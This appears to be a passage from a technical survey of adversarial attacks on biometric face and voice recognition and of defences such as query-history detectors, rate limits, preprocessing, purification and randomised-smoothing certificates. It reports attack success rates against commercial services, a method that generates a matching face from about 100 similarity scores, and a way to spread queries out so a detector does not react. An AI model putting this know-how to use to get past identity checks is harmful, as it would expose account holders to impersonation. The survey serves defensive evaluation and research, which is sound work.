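Similar queries are normal in face recognition. A door camera may send many nearly identical frames of one person, and an employee may stand in the same place every morning. In the *Query Provenance Analysis* tests on YouTube Faces videos, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of frames, PIHA 23.66%, and the graph-based detector 0.23%.

Park and colleagues found a similar problem with consecutive film frames of people's heads. Blacklight wrongly flagged 25.47% of the frames, PIHA 26.19% and their own detector 17.99%. Their detector's false-positive rate on shuffled general images was at most 0.03%, so an operator can't rely on rates measured with unrelated images.

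Lee and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on 100 series of surveillance stills, because the scores showed no pattern over time. Scores from a face camera might show one. As a person walks towards the camera, their face becomes larger and clearer, so its similarity to their reference photograph may rise steadily from frame to frame.

### Slow attacks and rate limits

A detector can't store every query forever, and Li and colleagues expect Blacklight's operator to clear its store every day or two. A patient attacker can send a few queries, stop before the detector reacts and continue after the store is cleared. *Query Provenance Analysis* estimates that an attack spread out this way would take 333 days, based on an average attack of 6,721 queries and a detector that reacts after about 20.

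Results varied widely around that average. On the CelebA-HQ faces, SurFree needed 191 queries when there was no defence, and the detector caught the attack after about 18 queries. By the same calculation, an attacker using SurFree could make the classifier misidentify a face in about 11 days. The three attacks aimed at a chosen identity would take between 219 and 444 days.

A rate limit has a similar effect without comparing queries. At ten attempts a day, the 167 queries that SurFree needed against Blacklight would take 17 days, and the 8,931 that QEBA needed would take almost two and a half years. Few honest users would notice such a limit, but to slow an attacker this much, it has to apply to all of the attacker's accounts combined.

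Neither measure helps if the attacker can run the queries somewhere else. If a vendor sells the same recognition service to many customers, an attacker might develop the altered photograph through their own account and submit only the finished version to the bank. The bank's logs would show a single attempt. Feng and colleagues give $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries as typical of commercial services, so QEBA's 8,931 queries would cost about $9 to $13.

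## Tests on complete face recognition systems and commercial services

Most of the tests so far sent altered inputs straight to a recognition model, or to a model with one defence in front of it. A complete face recognition system first detects, aligns and resizes the face, and these steps can disrupt an attack even though they weren't designed to. Commercial services have such steps too, and may also have undisclosed defences.

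### Face detectors as accidental defences

Croft and colleagues measured this effect for dodging attacks. They altered 3,000 portraits of 300 people from the CelebA-HQ collection with three gradient attacks, LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM. The attacker knew the recognition model, ArcFace, but not which of seven face detectors and four resizing methods the system used.

When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. A mismatch cut the success rate by as much as 78%, from 100% to 22%, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the pair of detectors. The table shows some of the results for LowKey:

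| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 53% |

In 23 of the 42 mismatched pairs, LowKey still succeeded at least 90% of the time. A system that used OpenCV's detector would have stopped between a third and three-quarters of mismatched attacks, while one that used Dlib's would have stopped at most a fifth.

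Each detector draws a different box around the face, so the perturbation is shifted and rescaled by the time it reaches the model. The resizing method mattered little as long as the crop stayed the same. The only exception was nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest method. MIM attacks built with it barely worked on any system, including one that resized images the same way.

Attackers who don't know which face detector a system uses can build a perturbation that works across many crops and sizes. Croft and colleagues did this with five detectors and four resizing methods at once. Against a system with OpenCV's detector, this raised the success rate of the LowKey attack built for MTCNN from 66% to 90%. They report an improvement of up to 27%, apparently by dividing this 24-point gain by the new rate. The detectors used to build the attack came from the same software library as those in the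 test, so the gain may be smaller against a detector the attacker has never seen.

### Adding alignment

Croft and colleagues used already aligned portraits and did not test alignment as a separate step, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) did in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They noticed that most recent work on dodging shrinks the whole photograph to the model's input size, whereas deployed systems detect, align and crop the face first. They scored the same altered photographs both ways, using 1,000 portraits and recognition models that the attacker had not used.

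The momentum attack that Croft and colleagues call MIM succeeded 54.8% of the time with whole photographs, but only 24.4% of the time with face detection and alignment. An earlier attack by the same researchers concentrates its changes on the face, and its success rate fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

The momentum attack is fragile because its fine detail has to line up with the exact points where the software samples the image. Moving those points by half a pixel of the resized image lowered the attack's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. The second attack uses coarser patterns, and its success rate fell by at most 3.5 points.

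An attacker who includes alignment when building the perturbation recovers most of the loss. The momentum attack's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the second attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. The gains were nearly the same when the system used a different detector from the attacker's, because alignment moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the same positions whichever detector finds them. The large differences between detectors that Croft and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller in a system that aligns faces itself.

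All of these results are for dodging. Parlayıcı and colleagues retested two published impersonation methods and found that, with properly set match thresholds, realistic preprocessing did not clearly reduce their success rates. One method's rate fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and the other's rose by 8.1 points. An operator protecting a login, where impersonation is the main threat, therefore has little reason to count on accidental protection from preprocessing.

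The thresholds had a larger effect. Many papers copy the same four thresholds, which are meant to let in 1% of impostors but let in 2.3 to 5.4% when the model receives whole photographs. Correcting them cut one method's impersonation rate from 30.2% to 14.1%, so some published rates may be about twice as high as they should be.

Ordinary preprocessing is an unreliable defence, even against dodging. Many detectors are public, and an attacker can try several or work out a system's preprocessing from its outputs. The protection could also disappear when a vendor updates the detector, and the operator would have no reason to notice.

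### Ready-made attacks on commercial matchers

Deb and colleagues tested two unnamed commercial face matchers with attacks built entirely on FaceNet. They set each matcher's threshold to accept 0.1% of impostors. Their own attack, AdvBiom, uses a neural network to alter the parts of the face that matter most for recognition.

| Attack | Dodging, matcher A | Dodging, matcher B | Impersonation, matcher A | Impersonation, matcher B |
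|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBiom | 83.0% | 60.7% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| PGD | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 32.5% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 4.7% |

An operator who tested matcher B only with PGD would have thought it almost immune to dodging. Impersonation succeeded less often than dodging, except with PGD on matcher B, where it succeeded more often. AdvBiom's impersonation rate of about 20% is still roughly 200 times the rate for impostors who alter nothing. These tests date from 2023 or earlier, and both products may have changed since.

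Some more recent tests are hard to use because they report only average scores. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tested altered portraits on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, and reports the average confidence that each portrait matched the intended person. An average doesn't show how many portraits would have passed a service's match threshold. With a threshold of 80, an average of 70 could mean that half the portraits passed, if half scored 95 and half scored 45, or that none did, if they all scored 70.

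### Generating a new face from 100 scores

Two papers from Hanyang University in Seoul describe a different kind of attack. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance, without adjusting them to the system's answers, and does not alter a photograph. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) uses this attack to create faces that a recognition system matches to a target person they do not resemble.

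The similarity score between the target and a known face measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. With scores against enough different faces, an attacker can approximately locate the target's embedding, much as distances to several landmarks locate a person on a map. Separately trained recognition models arrange faces in similar ways, so the attacker can use their own model to generate a face for that location.

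For $k$ scores and an embedding of $d$ numbers, the expected squared cosine similarity between the target and the reconstructed direction is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{k}{d}$$

This assumes that the known faces point in directions unrelated to the target's. With 100 scores and 512 numbers, the typical similarity is $\sqrt{100/512}$, or 0.44. Kim and colleagues note that many systems set their acceptance threshold at 0.34 or lower, which leaves room for some error in generating the face.

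The attack was tested on CompareFaces, an Amazon service that returns a confidence score for two faces. With 100 scores per target and the default threshold of 80 out of 100, the attack succeeded in 66.62% to 93.87% of cases across eight combinations of photographs, face generator and chosen gender. An attempt counted as a success only if the generated face matched the target and appeared to be of the chosen gender, which was different from the target's.

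The figure of 100 doesn't include the comparisons the attacker has to make among the known faces, which total 4,950 if each pair is compared once. These comparisons don't involve the target, so the attacker can make them in advance and reuse the results. Without them, success rates fell to between 24% and 72%.

At the threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the 2025 attack succeeded at most 13.7% of the time in the same tests. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, whose lead author is a different Kim, then improved the choice of known faces, the use of the scores and the face generator. The table compares the results on Amazon's service:

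| Attack | Scores per target | Success at threshold 80 | Success at threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 attack without scores | 0 | 0–48% | 0–7% |
| 2025 attack with scores | 100 | 67–94% | 0–14% |
| Older attack, run again in 2026 | 100 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 2026 attack | 100 | 99.9% | 92.8% |

The last two rows use the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection and count any match as a success, so they can't be compared directly with the first two. On two other collections, the 2026 attack succeeded 95% and 97% of the time at the threshold of 99.

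The 2026 attack also succeeded 33% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, against three public models with thresholds set to accept one impostor in a million. These thresholds were 0.52 to 0.55, although the formula above gives a similarity of only 0.44 for 100 scores. The attack does better because faces are not spread evenly across the dimensions, so well-chosen known faces reveal more than random directions would. A very low false match rate is therefore little evidence that a system will resist this attack.

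The 2025 attack suits an attacker who has a photograph of the target and wants a different-looking face that matches it. The 2026 attack requires no photograph, only scores against the system's enrolled face, so it is closer to breaking into a stranger's account.

### Which external defences could stop it

A generated face is hard to purify because it has no small perturbation to remove and no original photograph to restore. A purifier that preserves the identity of honest users' faces would probably preserve the false match too. Query-history detectors would also have little to detect, since each query shows a different face rather than a slightly changed version of an earlier one.

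Both points are inferences from how the attack works. Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that their attack avoids the repeated, adjusted queries that such detectors look for, but neither their main experiments nor those in *Breaking High Confidence* included a purifier or a query-history detector. Amazon may have had its own defences, but if so, they did not prevent the attacks.

If the attacker uses the same known faces for every target, a detector that compares queries across all accounts could still recognise them the second time. The attacker could respond by preparing several sets of faces. A detector trained to recognise AI-generated faces may also be more useful here than one trained to recognise perturbations.

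Simpler measures may work better than either purification or query history. The attack needs scores, so an operator can block this version by returning only "match" or "no match". Limiting attempts also helps. At the threshold of 99, the 2026 attack rarely succeeded with few queries, and its success rate rose sharply only after about 50. A bank that locks an account after five failures would not give the attacker that many scores.

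Hiding scores has limits because an insider could still read them, as Kim and colleagues pointed out in 2026. An attacker with a photograph of the target can also get scores through their own account with the vendor. The 2025 paper suggests that hiding scores might conflict with European Union rules on explaining automated decisions, but it doesn't show that those rules require a numerical score.

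Vendors can also train models whose embeddings are arranged differently from those of public models. In the 2026 tests, one such model reduced the attack's success rate to 0.13% at a false match rate of one in a million. The attacker's model stayed the same in that test, so the result does not show what would happen if the attacker adapted. An operator can't retrain a sealed system, but could ask the vendor whether its model was trained this way when choosing a product.

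### When the attacker rents the same service

Many companies build their face checks on a commercial service and publicly name it. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) examines an attacker who buys access to the same service and uses it to prepare master faces, each designed to match many people. The attacker then has only 5 to 30 attempts on the real system.

With thresholds set to let in one impostor in 10,000, master faces got in 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as ordinary impostors with the same number of attempts. At one in 100,000, they got in 1.75 to 9.50 times as often. The absolute risk to one account is small. At the first setting, an ordinary impostor with 30 attempts would get in about 0.3% of the time, and the largest increase would bring this to about 2.4%. That may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which account they break into.

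The vendors' rate limits would hardly slow these attacks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists a limit of 20 requests a minute for the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and a default of 10 a second for the paid version. Collecting 100 scores would take five minutes on the free version, and an attack with 9,000 queries would take 15 minutes on the paid one. These limits apply to each customer's use of the service, so an operator still needs its own limit on attempts per user.

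Kim and colleagues also tried the 2025 attack on dating apps. They generated new faces from their own selfies, used these faces as profile pictures, and then took the apps' live face checks as themselves. The apps issued verification badges even though the people in the profile pictures looked different from the researchers and in some cases appeared to be of another gender. At least two of the apps reportedly use Amazon's service. The researchers used only their own faces, so the test shows that the attack can work on a finished product but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

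### Cameras and microphones

In the tests on Amazon's service, the researchers submitted image files directly. A system that captures the face with a camera is harder to attack, because printing or displaying a generated face changes its appearance and the system may check for a live person.

The difference between digital and physical tests can be large. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face-paint patterns for dodging. When they used an image generator to simulate the most effective pattern, ten recognition models recognised the person only 26% of the time on average. They then took 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers with and without the patterns painted on their faces. The models' average accuracy fell from 99.5% without paint to 80.2% with the same pattern.

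Recognition rates varied widely around this average. One version of FaceNet recognised the painted volunteers only 48.7% of the time, while five of the ten models stayed above 90%. Several volunteers also said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the phones' thresholds are stricter, which would make it easier for the paint to prevent a match. They give no count of these failures, and the phones may have stayed locked for other reasons, such as an anti-spoofing check.

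Attackers of voice systems must get past both the speaker recogniser and any check for fake speech. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) assumes that the attacker clones the victim's voice from as little as 10 seconds of public audio, submits the clone to the login system and keeps adjusting it according to the responses. It considers systems that return a score, such as Microsoft's Azure speaker verification, and systems that return only a decision. A purifier cannot restore the clean original of cloned speech because, as with a generated face, there isn't one.

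*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists several other black-box attacks, including one from 2023 that works when played through a loudspeaker. That attack was less effective against a system based on the speech model Wav2Vec2, so results for one voice system may not apply to another.

### Why field tests are hard to interpret

Commercial services change outside researchers' control. The older attack in the table above reportedly succeeded 27.0% of the time at Amazon's default threshold, but only 21.1% of the time when Kim and colleagues reran it in 2026. They suspect that Amazon updated its model between the two tests, but could not confirm it. An operator who added a filter during that time could easily have credited the filter with the drop.

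Vendors don't disclose their defences, so a failed attack is hard to interpret. The recognition model may be robust, a hidden detector may have stopped the attack, or the service may crop faces in an unexpected way. Each explanation has different implications for an attacker who tries again. A successful attack is easier to interpret because it got past any defences the service had.

Amazon does not publish the formula for its confidence score, so outsiders can't convert a threshold of 99 into a false match rate without measuring it. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two commercial services and found that, for one of them, no threshold gave a false match rate of 1%. Comparing attack success rates between such services is therefore risky even when the thresholds look the same.

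### What official evaluations cover

Operators often rely on standards and official tests when choosing a product. The main international standard for testing resistance to masks, printed photographs and similar tricks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO/IEC (2023) limits it to attacks made at the capture device during presentation, so an adversarial photograph uploaded as a file is out of scope. A printed adversarial sticker or a painted face seems to be in scope, but a laboratory following the standard may not test one. ISO/IEC describes the standard as covering test methods, the reporting of results and a classification of known attack types. It does not cover the security of the whole system.

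*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, gives guidance on detecting attacks that bypass the camera and on planning tests of such detection. Its published scope does not mention adversarial perturbations. A system that detects injection would stop a perturbed injected image like any other, but passing such a test would not show that the recognition model can resist the perturbation. The specification leaves out presentation attacks, and CEN approved it only provisionally, for an initial three years. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for an international counterpart, has a similar scope.

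NIST's face recognition evaluations measure accuracy, and their one-to-one test reports results at a false match rate of one in a million for impostors who have not altered their photographs. Matcher B in the tests by Deb and colleagues was among the top performers in NIST's evaluation, yet AdvBiom's dodging attack succeeded against it 60.7% of the time. To learn how a product handles adversarial inputs, an operator has to ask the vendor for a separate test or arrange one.

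## What mathematical results say about the limits

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone ran. Some proofs about external defences give reasons to doubt strong claims, and others guarantee that a decision will not change, but only for very small perturbations.

### A filter and a classifier make another classifier

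Suppose an operator puts a fixed transformation $T$ in front of a classifier $f$. The defended system gives one answer for each input:

$$h(x) = f(T(x))$$

So $h$ is a classifier, and it can have adversarial examples too. The attacker only has to find an input near $x$ on which $h$ gives the wrong answer. This is also true if $T$ is an elaborate purifier. It is true if $f$ is a face matcher as well, because a matcher with a fixed reference photograph is a classifier with two labels, match and non-match.

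Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, and a tiny change can flip the answer for an input close enough to it. An external defence is therefore not immune by design, but this doesn't prove that ordinary photographs lie close to the boundary. A filter that turned every photograph into the same grey square would leave no adversarial examples, but the system would be useless because it would always give the same answer. A better filter could in principle move the boundary away from ordinary photographs and make the filtered classifier $h$ more robust than the original classifier $f$.

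### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the altered input correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

He treats the detector and the classifier behind it as one system that either gives a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this system he builds a classifier that always gives a label and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. When it receives an input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

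1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 levels and the attacker has changed each pixel value by at most 4. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search covers every image within 4 levels of it. The clean image is one of these, so the search must find at least one image that the detector accepts. Any accepted image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the clean image. The detector is robust at that distance, so the accepted image has the correct label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

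This classifier is impractical because its search is intractable when the detector is a neural network. The number of possible 112-by-112 colour images within 4 levels of a given one has about 36,000 digits. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, holds back robust classifiers. He therefore argues that a claim to detect attacks at 8 levels should be about as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at 4.

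He applied this check to 14 published detectors. When a paper gave no overall figure for robustness, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector for small photographs had a claimed accuracy of 75% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

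Feature squeezing was one of the 12. Its ImageNet results implied 67% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier Tramèr had. By 2022, a method described below could guarantee 71.1% at that distance, which shows that the check can make a claim look implausible without disproving it. Stronger attacks had nonetheless already broken feature squeezing, as Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Denoised Smoothing*.

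The theorem still allows a detector to cover changes about twice as large as a classifier can. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On small photographs, one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 levels, and one classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4.

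The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not. The proof also applies only to detectors that evaluate each input by itself, so it sets no limit on query-history detectors.

### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation (giving a correct answer despite the attack). In its model, a trainer publishes a classifier $f$, an attacker studies it and submits inputs, and a defender responds. A defender that detects either flags the inputs or accepts $f$'s answers. A defender that mitigates can flag the inputs or replace $f$'s answers with its own. Neither may flag ordinary inputs often. All parties have limited computing time, but the attacker can submit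 any input because there is no perturbation budget.

For classification, they proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate them by returning $f$'s answer together with the flag. In the other direction, the defender compares the mitigated answer with $f$'s and flags the input if they differ, since two correct labels must agree. Feature squeezing and the voice detector of Bai and colleagues use much the same comparison. Unlike Tramèr's constructions, these conversions take little extra computing.

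The result is weaker than it may sound, because a defence by mitigation is allowed to flag an input instead of returning an answer. *FaceGuard* showed that an operator who can detect an altered face can't necessarily recover the person's identity.

Mitigation and detection are not equivalent for generative tasks, which have many correct answers. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed one such task that allows mitigation but not detection. Their proof assumes the existence of identity-based fully homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on encrypted data), publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs (short proofs that keep the underlying data secret), and digital signatures that nobody can forge. This separation doesn't carry over to biometric verification, where two samples either come from the same person or don't.

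Their model also assumes that the trainer is honest and can pass private information to the defender. An operator with a sealed product does not receive this information and has to trust that the vendor has not planted a backdoor.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that a small perturbation of the input won't change the decision. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, gets a decision for each copy and returns the most common one. This can work even if the noise doesn't remove the perturbation, because a small change to the input can only slightly change the share of copies that get each decision.

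Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and a noisy copy of $x$ matches the enrolled reference with probability $p$, which is above one half. The smoothed decision is then a match for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ length is less than

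$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. $R$ is called the certified radius.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by the length of $\delta$ without changing its shape. The proof assumes nothing about the model except that a share $p$ of the original cloud matches, so it has to allow for the worst model that fits this description. That model's decision boundary is a flat wall at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud. After the move, the share of copies still on the matching side is

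$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is less than $R$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28$, or about 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.2 could reduce the share of matching copies from 90% to about 68%, which is still a majority.

The guarantee that changes smaller than the radius won't alter the decision holds for any model, even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited queries. It doesn't ensure that the decision is correct, so a false match can be as stable as a true one. The guarantee also applies to a photograph that has already been altered. If the submitted photograph has a radius of 0.32 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have received the same decision.

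### How small the guaranteed changes are

A perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly over a 112-by-112 colour face image, changes each value by about 0.4 of a grey level. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 6.1, which is 19 times the 0.32 radius. An attacker limited to that radius could change about 100 values by 8 levels each if the rest stayed unchanged.

More noise gives a larger radius, but only if the model can still recognise the face. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. With that much noise, covering a change of 8 levels everywhere would require $p$ to be at least 0.9999999994. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence would take about 12 billion noisy copies, even if every one of them matched.

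### Certifying a sealed model through queries

Most models recognise noisy images badly unless trained on them, as Cohen and colleagues' model was. To avoid retraining, Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the model. In their method, called denoised smoothing, the system adds noise to each copy of the image, removes as much of it as possible, and then queries the model. The guarantee applies to the denoiser and the model together, as a single classifier. The operator can estimate $p$ by counting the model's answers, without seeing its weights or scores.

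In the black-box version, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 4% without a denoiser to 31% with one. Training the denoiser using the protected classifier gave 33%, so lacking access to the model lowered guaranteed accuracy by only two percentage points. They also certified the image-labelling services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. The denoisers gave better guarantees than noise alone, but none of these tests involved face recognition.

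Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. They ran it for a single step because classifiers were more accurate on the resulting images than on images put through the full series of denoising steps. They suspect that each further step destroys some information about the original image. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each method classified correctly with a guarantee at the given radius. The second column shows the radius spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image.

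| Radius | Levels per value | Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | Salman and colleagues, black-box | Carlini and colleagues, public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 31% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 12% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | – | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | – | 13.1% |

The strong results in the last column come partly from a better classifier, which was 88.6% accurate on unaltered photographs before smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing lowered that accuracy to 82.8%. The largest radius in the table is only a quarter of the usual budget of 8 levels.

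Later work has mostly made certification faster or changed the trade-offs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, but the diffusion-based methods still guarantee higher accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how to train the classifier to handle denoised images, which differ from the images it originally learned from. A black-box operator can't do this training.

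### Sampling costs and abstentions

An operator never knows $p$ exactly and has to estimate it cautiously from a limited number of copies. If 90 of 100 copies match, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above about 0.78, which reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.19. Even when every copy matches, the number of copies limits the radius. The table shows this limit for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence. Its costs assume $1 per 1,000 queries, the lower of the two typical prices that Feng and colleagues give.

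| Noisy copies, all matching | Largest certified radius | Levels per value on a 112-by-112 face | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.5 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.8 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.1 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.3 | $100 |

Computing time is a problem too. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model and classifier took 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 10,000 copies they used for each ImageNet photograph would take about four hours.

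Computing the smoothed decision alone takes much less time than computing the radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained a decision from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds. The system abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. On a login system, each abstention would mean refusing another honest user.

An attacker can also cause abstentions on purpose by adding a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to even. An abstention doesn't let an impostor in, but it may be enough for someone trying to avoid a watchlist match.

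### Certificates for voices and faces

To certify speaker recognisers, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, average the embeddings of many noisy copies of a recording. Let $g(x)$ be this average, $c_1$ the embedding of the closest enrolled speaker and $c_2$ that of the second closest. The nearest speaker stays the same for every perturbation up to length $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi)$, where

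$$\varphi = \frac{g(x) \cdot (c_1 - c_2)}{2\,\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert_2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

An operator could calculate $\varphi$ from averaged similarity scores and the similarity between the two enrolled speakers, without seeing any embeddings.

The formula gives modest radii even in a favourable case. If the noise had no effect, the recording's embedding equalled $c_1$, and $c_2$ was perpendicular to it, $\varphi$ would be 0.85 and the radius would be $1.05\sigma$. At the noise level Bai and colleagues used, 0.01, the radius would be about 0.01. Their attack allows changes with an L2 norm of up to about 0.2 over three seconds of 16-bit speech at 16,000 samples a second, which is about 20 times that radius.

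Korzh and colleagues tested their method on several speaker recognition models, using the VoxCeleb collections of celebrity speech. They report larger certified radii than an earlier method for embeddings. But their guarantee concerns which enrolled speaker is closest, so it doesn't cover a system that must also reject speakers who aren't enrolled.

Noise causes more trouble when the recogniser has not learned to handle it. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used smoothing as a practical defence for speaker recognition and found that it also worked well against attacks limited by the maximum norm, for which it had no certificate. The researchers also had to fine-tune the recogniser to make it more robust.

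*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses open-set face verification. It uses a 1-Lipschitz condition, which means that an embedding can never move further than the input did. If an impostor's embedding has to move by 0.5 to produce a match, for example, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can succeed. The method needs a specially built recognition model, and the published implementation is a proof of concept, so it is an option for vendors rather than operators.

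An external certificate for a face matcher would probably look like the one in *Double Down on Defense* (2026) for systems that recognise copies of known images. The reference image is fixed, the attacker can change only the submitted image, and smoothing certifies that those changes won't break a match if they stay within a certain radius. The method also increases this radius by making an imperceptible change to the reference image in advance. An operator could try the same with enrolled photographs, but the paper covers only image copies.

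### Changes that the certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to the data that the system adds noise to. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) reports that processing the sound after adding the noise can change the size of perturbations by orders of magnitude. A guarantee for the acoustic features inside a recogniser therefore differs from a guarantee for the recording itself.

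In face recognition, too, if the operator adds noise to the aligned crop, the certificate doesn't cover a change to the original photograph that makes the face detector draw a different box. Adding noise to the whole photograph covers detection and alignment as well, but a radius of 0.32 spread evenly over a 1,024-by-1,024 colour photograph allows a change of only about 0.05 of a level per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, so a larger radius may make up part of this loss.

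Cohen and colleagues also proved that, if $p$ is all that is known about the model, Gaussian noise can't guarantee anything beyond the radius. A slight turn of the head or a one-pixel shift usually changes the image by much more than that. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method for certifying robustness to such changes, including the direction a face is turned, and tests it on 100 pairs of celebrity photographs. The method analyses the network layer by layer, so it doesn't work on a black-box model.

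Stickers are not limited to small changes, so they need different certificates. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* lists several, including PatchCleanser, which was built for image classification and covers parts of the image with two masks. On a face, a mask large enough to hide a sticker may also hide the eyes or nose that the matcher needs.

None of these guarantees cover the faces that Kim and colleagues generated, because there is no original image to measure a distance from. Smoothing could even certify a false match produced by such a face as stable.
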